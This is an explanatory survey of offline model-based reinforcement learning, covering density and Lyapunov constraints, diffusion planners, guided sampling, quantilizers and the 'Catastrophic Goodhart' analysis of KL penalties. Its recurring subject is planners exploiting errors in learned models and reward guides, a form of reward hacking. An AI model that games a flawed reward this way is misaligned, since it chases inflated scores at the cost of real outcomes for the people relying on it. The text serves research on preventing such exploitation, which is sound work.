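G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

The formula scores each possible future by the negative log-density of its rarest step, then selects the future with the lowest score, which is G.

Nobody can check infinitely many futures one by one, so Kang and colleagues compute G by repeated updates. They start with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and then apply the backup rule

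G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

The update rule resembles the one that trains an ordinary critic, but it keeps the worst value along the trajectory instead of adding up rewards. Each update passes a rare state's bad value one step further back.

For example, two actions might both have a density of 0.1 now, but the best available continuation after action A has a density of 0.001, while after action B the agent can stay at 0.1 indefinitely. With a density threshold of 0.05, the limit on G is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

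| Action | −ln P now | Largest −ln P later | G | Passes density threshold | Passes limit on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Yes | No |
| B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

Kang and colleagues sometimes multiply the second term of the backup rule by a discount factor γ below 1, which makes learning easier to analyse but weakens the protection. With γ = 0.9, a density of 0.001 eight steps ahead counts as 2.97 instead of 6.9, so it falls within the limit of 3.0. They used no discount in two of their three tasks and 0.9 in the third.

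The derivation also assumes that an action always has the same outcome. If the outcome is partly random, a safe continuation may exist on average but not after an unlucky step.

### Learning the function from a log

Kang and colleagues estimate the densities with a flow model and train a second network to represent G. A third network, a policy, learns to pick the next action with the lowest G, because an exact search over continuous actions is too slow.

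Choosing the lowest value of G brings the original problem back, because the policy will tend to select actions whose G the network underestimates, which makes dangerous steps look safe. This alternative to pessimism therefore needs some pessimism in its own training. Kang and colleagues add the conservative term from CQL with its sign reversed, because a high G is the cautious estimate. They also train two networks for G and use the higher value.

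The theory limits the average error of G over the logged data, but a planner needs G to be accurate at the particular points it chooses. With a finite set of states and actions, a limit on the average error also limits the error at each point, but the limit is looser at less probable points. If the average error is at most 0.01, the error at a point with a probability of 0.05 can't exceed 0.2, but at a point with a probability of 0.001 it could be as large as 10. With continuous states and actions, the theory can only limit the size of the region where G is badly wrong, and the planner's search could still lead there.

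### The limit on a hopping robot

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a fixed log:

- **Hopper:** the one-legged robot must move to a chosen position. The log contains 8.5 million steps by experts that hop forwards, hop backwards or stop, with random noise in their actions.
- **Lunar lander:** a spacecraft must land on a chosen pad without crashing.
- **SimGlucose:** a planner chooses insulin doses to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose near a target.

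Four planners used the same kind of learned dynamics model. One had a limit on G, one had a density threshold, one had a limit on the disagreement within an ensemble of five dynamics models, and one had no constraint. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density and ensemble constraints both improved on it, and the planner with the limit on G performed best on all three tasks.

For the hopper, they also tried setting the limit at different percentiles of the values in the log. At the loosest setting, which admits anything no worse than the worst logged step, the robot fell over, and rewards were low and failures frequent, much as without a constraint. At the middle setting, the robot hopped to its target. At the strictest, it stood still, which kept failures rare but earned little reward.

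Standing still fits the data, since the experts in the log sometimes stopped, but it doesn't accomplish the task. At the strictest setting, the planner probably did very little planning, because it uses the policy that minimizes G whenever none of its sampled actions meets the limit.

The middle threshold worked, but Kang and colleagues found it by running the robot at many thresholds. Their main comparison also uses the best threshold for each method. Someone with only logged data would have to choose a threshold without seeing which ones lead to falls.

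Two details of the set-up favour the Lyapunov method. First, all the planners looked only one step ahead, so the ordinary density threshold couldn't take later steps into account. A longer horizon might have narrowed the gap, though the number-line example proves that it can't always close it. Second, for the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues labelled by hand the points where an episode ended early as having low density, so the network for G was trained with direct information about which logged states were failures. They added no such labels in SimGlucose, and the limit on G still did best there.

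In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) applied the idea to a transformer that predicts both actions and future states. Before acting, the agent predicts several trajectories and scores them with a Lyapunov function. It then adds a safe segment to its input as an example to continue from, which changes its behaviour without retraining. They report that this cut safety costs and failures by up to half, with no loss of return.

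Han and colleagues' function measures how often the agent would visit each state and action, instead of the density of the logged data alone. They estimate these frequencies partly from the imagined trajectories. If the learned model wrongly predicts that the agent will often visit a state, that error alone can make the state look familiar, so the safety check isn't independent of the model's errors.

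### Restricting a policy to the logged actions

A constraint can also be built into the policy, so that no action needs checking afterwards. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called C-LAP. Like BREMEN, C-LAP trains a policy inside a learned model and doesn't search for plans at run time.

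C-LAP first learns a generative model of states and actions together. The model represents each action by a code of twelve numbers, called a latent action. It learns two things about these codes:

- A prior gives the distribution of codes for the logged actions in each state, as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A decoder turns a state and a code back into an action.

The policy then outputs a number v between −1 and 1 for each part of the code, and C-LAP sets that part to

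u = μ + v ε σ

where ε is the width of the permitted band in standard deviations. If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and ε is 2, the policy can choose any value from 0.1 to 0.9. Inside the band it pays no penalty for departing from the most common behaviour, so C-LAP constrains support instead of KL divergence.

The band constrains the policy less than it appears to, because it limits each of the twelve numbers separately. If ε is 2, the policy can set all twelve to two standard deviations from the mean at once. The prior density there is about 18 nats lower than at a typical sample, a factor of more than 60 million. The decoder may still turn such a code into a sensible action, but it has seen few like it in training.

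The table gives average normalized scores from Alles and colleagues, who ran all four methods themselves. MOBILE, a pessimistic method, penalizes steps where an ensemble's predictions lead to different value estimates. PLAS uses latent actions without a dynamics model. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Tasks | C-LAP | PLAS | MOPO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
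| Locomotion (12 datasets) | 89.3 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 69.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

C-LAP does best where the log contains good, consistent behaviour. On Hopper's expert data it scores 110.5, against 26.2 for MOPO and 78.6 for MOBILE. The decoder turns almost any permitted code into an expert-like action, so even an untrained policy performs well there. On HalfCheetah's medium data, where a good policy has to improve on the log, C-LAP scores 56.2, against 77.3 for MOBILE. Alles and colleagues left out the datasets of random actions because a generative model of random actions gives the policy little guidance.

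C-LAP also leads on average when the agent sees camera images instead of exact positions and speeds. On V-D4RL, an image-based counterpart of D4RL, it averages 58.8, compared with 31.5 for the better of two uncertainty-penalizing methods.

### Errors in the density model

A density model is also learned, so a planner can exploit its errors as well as the dynamics model's. Boney and colleagues raise this objection but claim that it doesn't apply to their autoencoder because it learns the gradient of the log-density directly. This is unconvincing because a network can also get a gradient wrong. In the nearest documented case, Alles and colleagues removed C-LAP's band on the policy's codes for the Walker2d datasets but kept the decoder, which had learned only from logged actions. Returns collapsed while the critic's value estimates rose well above the values in the log. They attribute this to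 the policy moving to codes that are improbable under the prior, where the decoder no longer keeps actions close to the data. Training also collapsed with a band ten standard deviations wide, but widths from 0.5 to 3 made little difference on three of the four datasets. This case involves a trained policy instead of a run-time planner, and errors in the critic and the dynamics model contributed to the collapse. Even so, it shows that a generative model may not keep an optimizer near the data unless something also limits the inputs the optimizer can give it.

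## How does a diffusion planner turn planning into sampling?

In C-LAP, an optimizer chooses the inputs to the generative model. A diffusion planner instead gives its model random noise, which the model refines step by step into a plan. If the model is well trained, the plan resembles the logged trajectories without any search. To get a good plan rather than just a typical one, the planner biases the refinement towards high returns or a goal.

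### Generating data by removing noise

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to repair it. Each training example mixes a logged data point x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

x_k = √m_k · x₀ + √(1 − m_k) · ε

Here k is the noise level, which runs from 1 to K. m_k falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the data remains. A network receives x_k and k, and learns to predict ε by minimizing squared error. For example, if x₀ is 1, m_k is 0.64 and ε is −0.5, the noisy value x_k is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, we can recover x₀ as (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1.

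Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise at level K. The network predicts the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean data. The sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate, adds a little noise, and repeats at the next level down. More precisely, it draws x_{k−1} from a Gaussian whose mean μ is a weighted sum of x_k and the clean estimate, and whose variance Σ shrinks as k falls.

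Removing noise gradually matters when the data contain alternatives. Suppose again that half the logged drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left (−1) and half one metre to the right (+1). For a noisy position of 0.5, the best estimate of the original position is 0.17 when m_k is 0.1, 0.80 when m_k is 0.64, and almost exactly 1 when m_k is 0.9. At high noise levels the network averages the two sides, much as MBOP's cloned policy does. As sampling continues, random noise moves the position to one side or the other, and the estimates settle on the nearer side as the noise level falls.

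Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − m_k) gives an estimate of the gradient of the noisy data's log-density (An and Zhou, 2026, *DPDP*). Boney and colleagues used the same kind of gradient, learned by a denoising autoencoder, as a penalty. A diffusion model learns this gradient at every noise level and uses it to generate data.

### A plan as an array of numbers

Diffuser, by Janner and colleagues, applies this procedure to whole trajectories. It represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, each holding a state and the action taken there. If a state has 11 numbers and an action has 3, a 32-step plan has 448 numbers, which the network denoises together.

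An ordinary dynamics model predicts states one after another, so an early error affects every later prediction. Janner and colleagues generate all the time steps at once, partly to avoid this and partly because earlier steps in a plan can depend on later ones. The best first step towards a goal, for example, depends on where the goal is. However, this method doesn't guarantee that a planned action will lead from one planned state to the next, because the network has only learned which combinations of states and actions occur together in the log.

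The network is a U-Net, a design first used for images. It applies small filters along the time axis, so each prediction depends only on nearby columns. Each denoising step therefore makes neighboring parts of the plan more consistent with each other, and over repeated steps this consistency spreads across the whole plan. Because the same filters apply everywhere, the user can change the plan's length after training by starting from a longer or shorter array of noise. Janner and colleagues planned 32 steps ahead for the locomotion tasks and 384 for their largest maze.

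Training the diffusion model uses no rewards. It learns only p(τ), the density of logged trajectories, and the task enters at planning time through a second function h:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The planner should draw its plan from p̃, which favours plans that are both realistic and suited to the task. For a new task, we change h and keep the same diffusion model.

When the goal is to maximize reward, h is in effect exp(αJ(τ)), where J is the guide, a function that predicts a plan's return, and α is the guidance scale. Suppose the model gives three plans probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the guide predicts returns of 0, 1 and 2. At a guidance scale of 1, the probabilities become about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At a scale of 0.1, they become about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which is close to the model's original probabilities.

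MBOP uses the same kind of exponential to weight finished candidates, whereas Diffuser uses the guide to change a plan while generating it.

### The guided planning algorithm

Drawing exactly from p̃ isn't feasible, so Diffuser approximates it by adjusting every denoising step. This requires a separate network for the guide, which learns to predict the return of a logged trajectory from a noisy copy of it. The algorithm then works as follows:

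1. It observes the current state and fills the whole array with Gaussian noise.
2. The diffusion model takes the noisy plan and computes μ, the mean of a slightly cleaner plan.
3. The guide's gradient at μ gives the direction in which the predicted return rises fastest. The planner shifts the mean in that direction, to μ + αΣ∇J(μ).
4. It draws the next plan from a Gaussian with the shifted mean and variance Σ.
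5. It overwrites the first state of the plan with the state it observed.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left, which takes 20 rounds in the locomotion tasks and 100 in block stacking.
7. It executes the first action of the plan, observes the new state and starts again from fresh noise.

The shift in step 3 comes from the standard result that multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function moves the mean without changing the variance. If one number in the plan has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.04, the guide's slope is 5, and α is 0.1, the new mean is 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.32. A real guide is a neural network that is only roughly linear over short distances, so the shift is approximate.

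The shift is also proportional to the variance, so the guide has the most influence while the plan is still noisy. At that stage, the diffusion model has many rounds left to make the rest of the plan fit.

Fixing the first state in step 5 makes the plan start from the current state. Without this constraint, the sampler would produce a realistic trajectory that might start from any state.

Diffusion planning is slow because every action needs many passes through a large network. Janner and colleagues suggest a warm start, which adds some noise to the previous plan and then denoises it, instead of starting from pure noise. On one Walker2d dataset, this cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in performance.

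### Filling in the path to a goal

A diffusion planner can plan a path to a particular place without a guide by fixing the first and last states and generating everything in between. Image models fill in missing parts of a picture in the same way, which is called inpainting. After each denoising step, Diffuser overwrites the first state with the start and the last with the goal. The next step adjusts the neighbouring states to fit them, and over further steps the adjustments spread inwards until the path connects the start to the goal.

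Janner and colleagues tested this on Maze2D, a set of D4RL tasks in which the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Reaching the goal can take hundreds of steps. The log records a controller travelling between randomly chosen places in the maze. The table gives normalized scores. IQL is an offline method that learns a policy and a critic without a dynamics model.

| Maze | MPPI (true dynamics) | CQL | IQL | Diffuser |
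|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 33.2 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 113.9 |
| Medium | 10.2 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 121.5 |
| Large | 5.1 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 123.0 |
| Average | 16.2 | 7.7 | 47.0 | 119.5 |

MPPI planned with the true dynamics in this experiment, so it had no learned model to exploit. The gap between MPPI and Diffuser therefore isn't evidence that generating plans prevents exploitation. MPPI failed because it couldn't find a good plan. When none of the sampled action sequences reaches the goal, they all have a return of 0 and get equal weight, so their average is no better than the noise that produced them. Samples are less likely to reach the goal when the path is longer, which fits MPPI's decline from 33.2 in the smallest maze to 5.1 in the largest.

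So the maze result shows that Diffuser searches better over long horizons. It is little evidence about whether a guide can exploit the model, because the test used no guide. Filling in a path also suits this log particularly well, since the logged controller was travelling from one place to another.

The experiment does show that the planner adapts easily to new goals. When Janner and colleagues moved the goal at the start of every episode, Diffuser averaged a score of 129.4 without retraining. IQL's average fell to 16.9, even after they adapted and retrained it to take the goal as an input.

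They also tested flexibility with a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations from an automated planner and used it for three tasks. In the simplest, the arm builds a tower in any order, and Diffuser samples plans without h. In the other two, the arm has to stack the blocks in a given order or rearrange them to match a given layout. For these, h combines a classifier that recognizes the desired final arrangement with a term that rewards contact between the arm and the right block during the first 64 of the 128 planned steps.

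| Task | BCQ | CQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 0.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 |
| Given order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Rearrangement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Average | 0.0 | 8.1 | 54.4 |

A score of 100 means perfect stacking, and BCQ is another offline method without a dynamics model. Diffuser's lead on the first task must come from imitating the demonstrations better, because that task has no target arrangement. The other two tasks test whether it can adapt what it has learned to a given goal. The competing methods, which learned policies that take the goal as an input, fail completely on these tasks. Diffuser has more varied data here than MBOP had with its forward-walking robot, since the demonstrations already contain many different stacks.

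### Asking for a high return

Diffuser's guide has to score plans that are still mostly noise. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) do without this guide. Their Decision Diffuser trains a single model on trajectories labelled with their returns, scaled to between 0 and 1. To plan, it samples a trajectory from the model conditioned on a return of 1.

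A log contains mostly mediocre trajectories, so simply asking tends to produce plans that mediocre behaviour has diluted. Ajay and colleagues strengthen the request with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, they hide the return label a quarter of the time, so that the network learns to predict the noise both with the label (y) and without it (∅). At planning time, they combine the two predictions:

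ε̂ = ε(x_k, ∅) + ω [ε(x_k, y) − ε(x_k, ∅)]

The difference in brackets is how much the high-return label changes the prediction. At a guidance scale ω of 1, the formula gives the prediction with the label. Ajay and colleagues use values from 1.2 to 1.8, which exaggerate the label's effect. If the prediction is 0.2 without the label and 0.5 with it, an ω of 1.6 gives 0.2 + 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.68.

The planner also halves the variance at each denoising step, which makes sampling less random and steers it towards more probable plans. Removing the randomness altogether made the results worse.

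Decision Diffuser also differs in generating only states. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned state. It learns from ordinary logged transitions. Ajay and colleagues separate the two tasks because diffusion models are poorly suited to discrete actions, and because joint torques change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes them hard to generate.

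A block-pushing experiment supports the second reason. When actions were smooth changes in the gripper's position, generating states alone succeeded 88% of the time, and generating states with actions succeeded 87% of the time. When actions were torques, the rates were 85% and 72%. But the paper acknowledges that the inverse dynamics model can predict the wrong action when two consecutive planned states form a pair unlike any in the log.

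The label can also be a constraint instead of a return, and Ajay and colleagues combine several constraints by adding up the bracketed differences for each. In a simple test, they trained the model on paths that ended inside a circle of radius 1 or outside one of radius 0.7. When conditioned on both constraints, the model ended its path between the circles 91% of the time. On block stacking, Decision Diffuser succeeded with single constraints 60% of the time, compared with 52% for Diffuser. It did as well at putting three blocks in order, although each demonstration had satisfied only one constraint on a pair of blocks.

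Diffuser can plan for a reward that was not considered during training, if given a guide for it. Decision Diffuser can recombine the labels it was trained with, but it must be retrained to use a new kind of label.

Ajay and colleagues claim that their method avoids the risk of moving away from the data because it learns by fitting the data and uses no critic, but this argument covers only training. When planning, the method conditions the model on the highest return in the dataset, and a guidance weight ω above 1 pushes the plan beyond what the model would generate from that condition alone. Neither step guarantees that the plan will resemble the logged trajectories.

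### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Both planners can produce plans that no logged trajectory contains. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, then fixed a start and a goal that no single straight path connected. Diffuser generated a V-shaped plan that followed one line to its intersection with another, then turned onto the second.

The short filters help explain this. Along each arm of the V, every short stretch of the plan looks like part of a logged path. Only the corner is new, and no single filter covers both the plan's beginning and its end. In the driving example, a model with a narrow enough view of the trajectory could plan "left, right" in the same way, because each turn on its own resembles the logged data.

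Ajay and colleagues did something similar in an open maze. Their log had 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, and Decision Diffuser planned nearly straight paths from A to C. Most offline methods stitch by passing values back from one trajectory to another to learn which states lead to the goal, but Decision Diffuser did it without a critic. Both demonstrations are pictures of successful plans in simple two-dimensional settings, so they show that stitching is possible but not how often it works. They also can't show the danger of stitching, because no factor missing from the recorded state makes the corner riskier than the lines.

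Later methods are designed to stitch trajectories together. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) argues that most diffusion planners can only make plans of about the same length as their training trajectories. Its method, CompDiffuser, is trained only on short segments. To make a long plan, it denoises several segments in parallel and conditions each one on its neighbours so that they join smoothly.

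*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) criticizes methods that join two segments by averaging their overlap or overwriting one with the other. If one segment passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, averaging their shared point puts it on the obstacle. These methods also ignore that moving the end of a segment should change its interior. As a result, the plan may settle on one route slowly or not at all.

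### What later planners changed

*Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024) reviews 41 papers on the subject available by May 2024. Much of this work aims to reduce the computation that planning requires or to plan further into the future. For instance, Hierarchical Diffuser first generates a few widely spaced subgoals, and DiffuserLite generates a coarse plan and then fills in the details.

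With so many variations, it was unclear which ones mattered. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 models to find out. They searched for the best combination and then changed one component at a time. Several of Diffuser's choices turned out to be poor ones:

- **Guidance:** generating many plans without a guide and letting a critic pick the best can work better than guiding the sampling.
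- **Network:** a Transformer, which relates every step of the plan to every other, beat the U-Net on eight of nine datasets.
- **Spacing:** planning only every few steps helped in almost all cases. Forty states spaced five steps apart cover nearly 200 steps.
- **Actions:** recovering actions with an inverse dynamics model was much better for complicated robots and made no difference in Maze2D.

The finding about guidance matters most for exploitation, because a critic that picks among finished plans can choose a bad one but can't alter a plan the way a guide's gradient does. MAC also picks among finished samples.

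The Transformer's success is a little surprising, since the small receptive field of Diffuser's network was thought to make stitching possible. A network that processes the whole plan at once can evidently still stitch, at least on these benchmarks.

The resulting planner, Diffusion Veteran, averages 163.6 on Maze2D and 83.2 on AntMaze, compared with 119.5 and 13.3 for Diffuser. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes diffusion planners from diffusion policies, which generate only the next action. One such policy, Diffusion-QL, learns from a critic and makes no plan, yet it averages 159.8 on Maze2D and 80.5 on AntMaze in Lu and colleagues' table. Diffuser's large lead over IQL therefore doesn't show that long mazes require planning.

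Diffusion planning was also slow. Ajay and colleagues' planner took 1.26 seconds to choose each action in a simulated hopping task, or 0.48 seconds with a warm start, which did not reduce performance. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) saves time by leaving later steps of the plan noisier. Suppose a plan has four steps and there are 20 noise levels. The planner leaves the four steps at levels 0, 5, 10 and 15, so only the first is fully clean. After executing that step, it adds a new step of pure noise at the end, and five rounds of denoising bring the plan back to levels 0, 5, 10 and 15. It replans from scratch only when the predicted return of the updated plan falls too far below the earlier prediction, which happens about once every 37 steps in the locomotion tasks.

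This planner takes 0.07 seconds per action on average, compared with 0.73 for Diffuser and 1.61 for Decision Diffuser. It is only two to four times faster than a warm-started Diffuser, which is the fairer comparison.

*Consistency Trajectory Planning* (Wang, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka, 2025) goes further and trains a second network to turn noise into a finished plan in one step, by imitating the result of the slow process. A critic then chooses among the candidate plans, as in Diffusion Veteran. The paper reports comparable performance at more than 120 times the speed.

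An and Zhou turn to the last stage, where a planned state becomes an action. Several actions may lead to the same planned state, and an inverse dynamics model favours whichever was most common in the log. DPDP keeps the planned state but replaces this preference with that of a diffusion policy trained with a critic:

p*(a | s, g) ∝ p_I(a | s, g) · p_Q(a | s) / p_B(a | s)

Here g is the planned next state, p_I is the inverse dynamics model, p_Q is the critic-trained policy, and p_B is an imitation of the logged behaviour. Suppose two actions are equally likely to lead to g. The first was chosen 90% of the time in the log, but the critic-trained policy chooses the second 80% of the time. The inverse dynamics model would pick the first action with probability 0.9, whereas DPDP would pick the second with probability 0.8. If the second action were only half as likely as the first to lead to g,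 DPDP's probability of picking it would fall to about 0.67.

An and Zhou report that this combination achieves higher average returns on AntMaze and Maze2D than either the planner or the policy alone. However, it gives a critic's errors a new way to affect the executed action, but the planned state still limits which actions are likely.

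## Does sampling plans avoid exploitation, or only limit the search?

Diffuser samples plans from p(τ)h(τ), where p is the density of logged trajectories and h is the guide. A plan that is impossible under p therefore can't be selected, no matter how much the guide overestimates its value. Janner and colleagues present this approach as an answer to the problem of planners producing plans that look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories.

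They justify the formula with control as inference. In this framework, every step of a trajectory carries a hidden label, "optimal" or "not optimal", and the probability of "optimal" is exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability.) The probability that every step is optimal is then exp(J(τ)), where J(τ) is the total return. By Bayes' rule, trajectories in which every step is optimal have a density proportional to p(τ) exp(J(τ)). On this reading, the planner starts from what people usually do and infers what they probably did when it went well, rather than maximizing anything.

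### Guided sampling is a form of maximization

The same distribution also solves an optimization problem. Suppose a planner can choose any distribution q over plans, and that it maximizes

E_q[J] − (1/α) KL(q‖p)

which is the average predicted return minus a charge for departing from the logged trajectories. A higher guidance scale α makes departures cheaper.

Write p̃ for the guided distribution, p exp(αJ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p̃ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

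KL(q‖p̃) = KL(q‖p) − α E_q[J] + ln Z

and rearranging gives

E_q[J] − (1/α) KL(q‖p) = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) KL(q‖p̃)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The left-hand side is therefore highest when q equals p̃. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result for fine-tuning language models.

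We can check this on the earlier example of three plans with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicted returns of 0, 1 and 2. At an α of 1, guided sampling has an average predicted return of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, which is subtracted to give a score of 1.03. Sampling from the model without guidance scores 0.70. Always taking the third plan scores 0.39, because a KL divergence of 1.61 nats is subtracted from its return of 2.

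So guided sampling is maximization with a penalty on improbable plans. It is closely related to the density penalty that Boney and colleagues used, because the most probable plan under p̃ maximizes J + (1/α) ln p. A planner with a density penalty picks that plan, whereas a guided sampler samples a plan from p̃.

Penalizing improbable plans doesn't rule out exploitation. If one plan is 1,000 times less probable than another, the two become equally likely when the guide overrates the less probable one by 6.9/α. That is an error of 69 when α is 0.1, but only 0.69 when α is 10.

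### A worked example

Suppose a single number describes a plan, such as how far a robot leans forward, and this number has a standard normal distribution in the logged data. The guide predicts a return equal to the number, which is correct up to 2. Beyond 2, the robot falls over and earns nothing. Only 2.3% of logged trajectories have values above 2, so the guide had little data from which to learn this and extrapolates the straight line.

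Guided sampling moves the whole distribution up by α without changing its width, which costs α²/2 nats.

| α | KL divergence (nats) | Plans above 2 | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 8 | 97.7% | 4 | 0.04 |

The real return peaks at about 0.69 when the guidance scale α is near 1.5, then falls while the predicted return keeps rising. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with the cross-entropy method, where more iterations had the same effect as a higher α. A low α protects the planner here by weakening the search. At an α of 4, the planner still samples its plans, but nearly all of them exploit the guide's mistake.

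The best scale depends on where the guide's errors begin. If the guide were accurate up to 3 instead of 2, the best α would be about 2.1, but the planner can't determine from the formula which case it is in. The best scale also depends on the task. In one maze task in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025), a planner has to collect gold that lies off the shortest route, and the best guidance scale varied with the distance between the gold and the path the model would have generated without guidance.

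Rarity also gives less protection than one might expect, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of rarity, while the guide's error counts in full. Always choosing a value above 2 can add as little as 3.8 nats of divergence, and always choosing some one-in-a-million kind of plan can add as little as 13.8.

### Drawing many plans and keeping the best

A planner can instead draw N plans without guidance and keep the one with the highest predicted return, as MAC and Diffusion Veteran do. If no two plans tie, the KL divergence of the kept plan's distribution from the original is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 2.5 nats when N = 32.

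As with MAC's chunks, picking the best of N draws can't make any plan more than N times as likely as it was under p, whereas guided sampling has no such cap. Suppose the guide rates almost every plan at 0 but wrongly rates one plan in a million at 20. At an α of 1, exact guided sampling returns that plan 99.8% of the time, because it multiplies the plan's relative weight by exp(20), or about 485 million. The best of 32 draws is that plan about 0.003% of the time, even if the guide rates it at 20,000, because only the ranking matters.

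Quantilizers apply the same cap more directly. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced them in a paper that the institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With a q of 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

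Suppose every action also has a hidden cost, which the utility function leaves out. Picking from the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any cost that is never negative

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times as harmful as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

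The bound is only useful if the base distribution has a low average cost. *When to use quantilization* also emphasizes that the bound assumes hidden effects can only be harmful. If half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000 units, the base distribution looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. The essay also criticizes maximizing a mixture of reward and log-probability, which is what a density penalty does. Such a planner tends to settle on a single action, so there is no limit on the loss if that action has a huge hidden cost.

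A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* recommends keeping the best of N samples, which is simpler and almost as good. The leaning robot example shows how the methods differ. In the table, each method has a predicted return of about 1.76.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Plans above 2 | Real return | Greatest increase in a plan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided sampling, α = 1.76 | 1.5 | 41% | 0.66 | No limit |
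| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 31% | 1.03 | 16 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 23% | 1.22 | 10 times |

Guided sampling has the lowest KL divergence, as the derivation requires, but also the lowest real return, because it favours the very highest ratings, which are the wrong ones in this example. The quantilizer treats everything in the top 10% alike. Its advantage would disappear if the guide's errors were spread evenly over all ratings. The example suggests one reason why Lu and colleagues sometimes got better results from picking among unguided plans than from guiding them.

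All these limits apply to a single decision, but a planner makes a new one every few steps. Ten successive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely. That does little harm if each action is harmless regardless of the others, but it matters if the actions are dangerous in combination. MIRI's summary lists repeated decisions as a situation that quantilizers handle badly. For MAC, the limit of about 3.5 nats per chunk allows up to 350 nats over an episode of 1,000 steps.

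### Extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can make up for a faulty reward. They were considering language model fine-tuning, where a policy maximizes a learned reward minus a KL penalty, but guided sampling solves the same objective. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

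If the prediction error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average predicted return while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily small. Suppose that the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion plans and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time adds about 15 to its average predicted return, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 plans also adds about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Such a policy behaves like the original almost all the time, so its real value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

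With a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every α above zero, so the distribution that guided sampling is supposed to draw from doesn't exist.

Capping each plan's probability limits the damage but doesn't make the selection useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only plans that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the remaining plans back to what it was before any were removed. This happens because the highest-scoring plans are those with the largest errors, and they are no better on average than the others.

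If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal, and the errors have a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 but are zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans goes to 0, because the top scores belong to mediocre plans with large positive errors.

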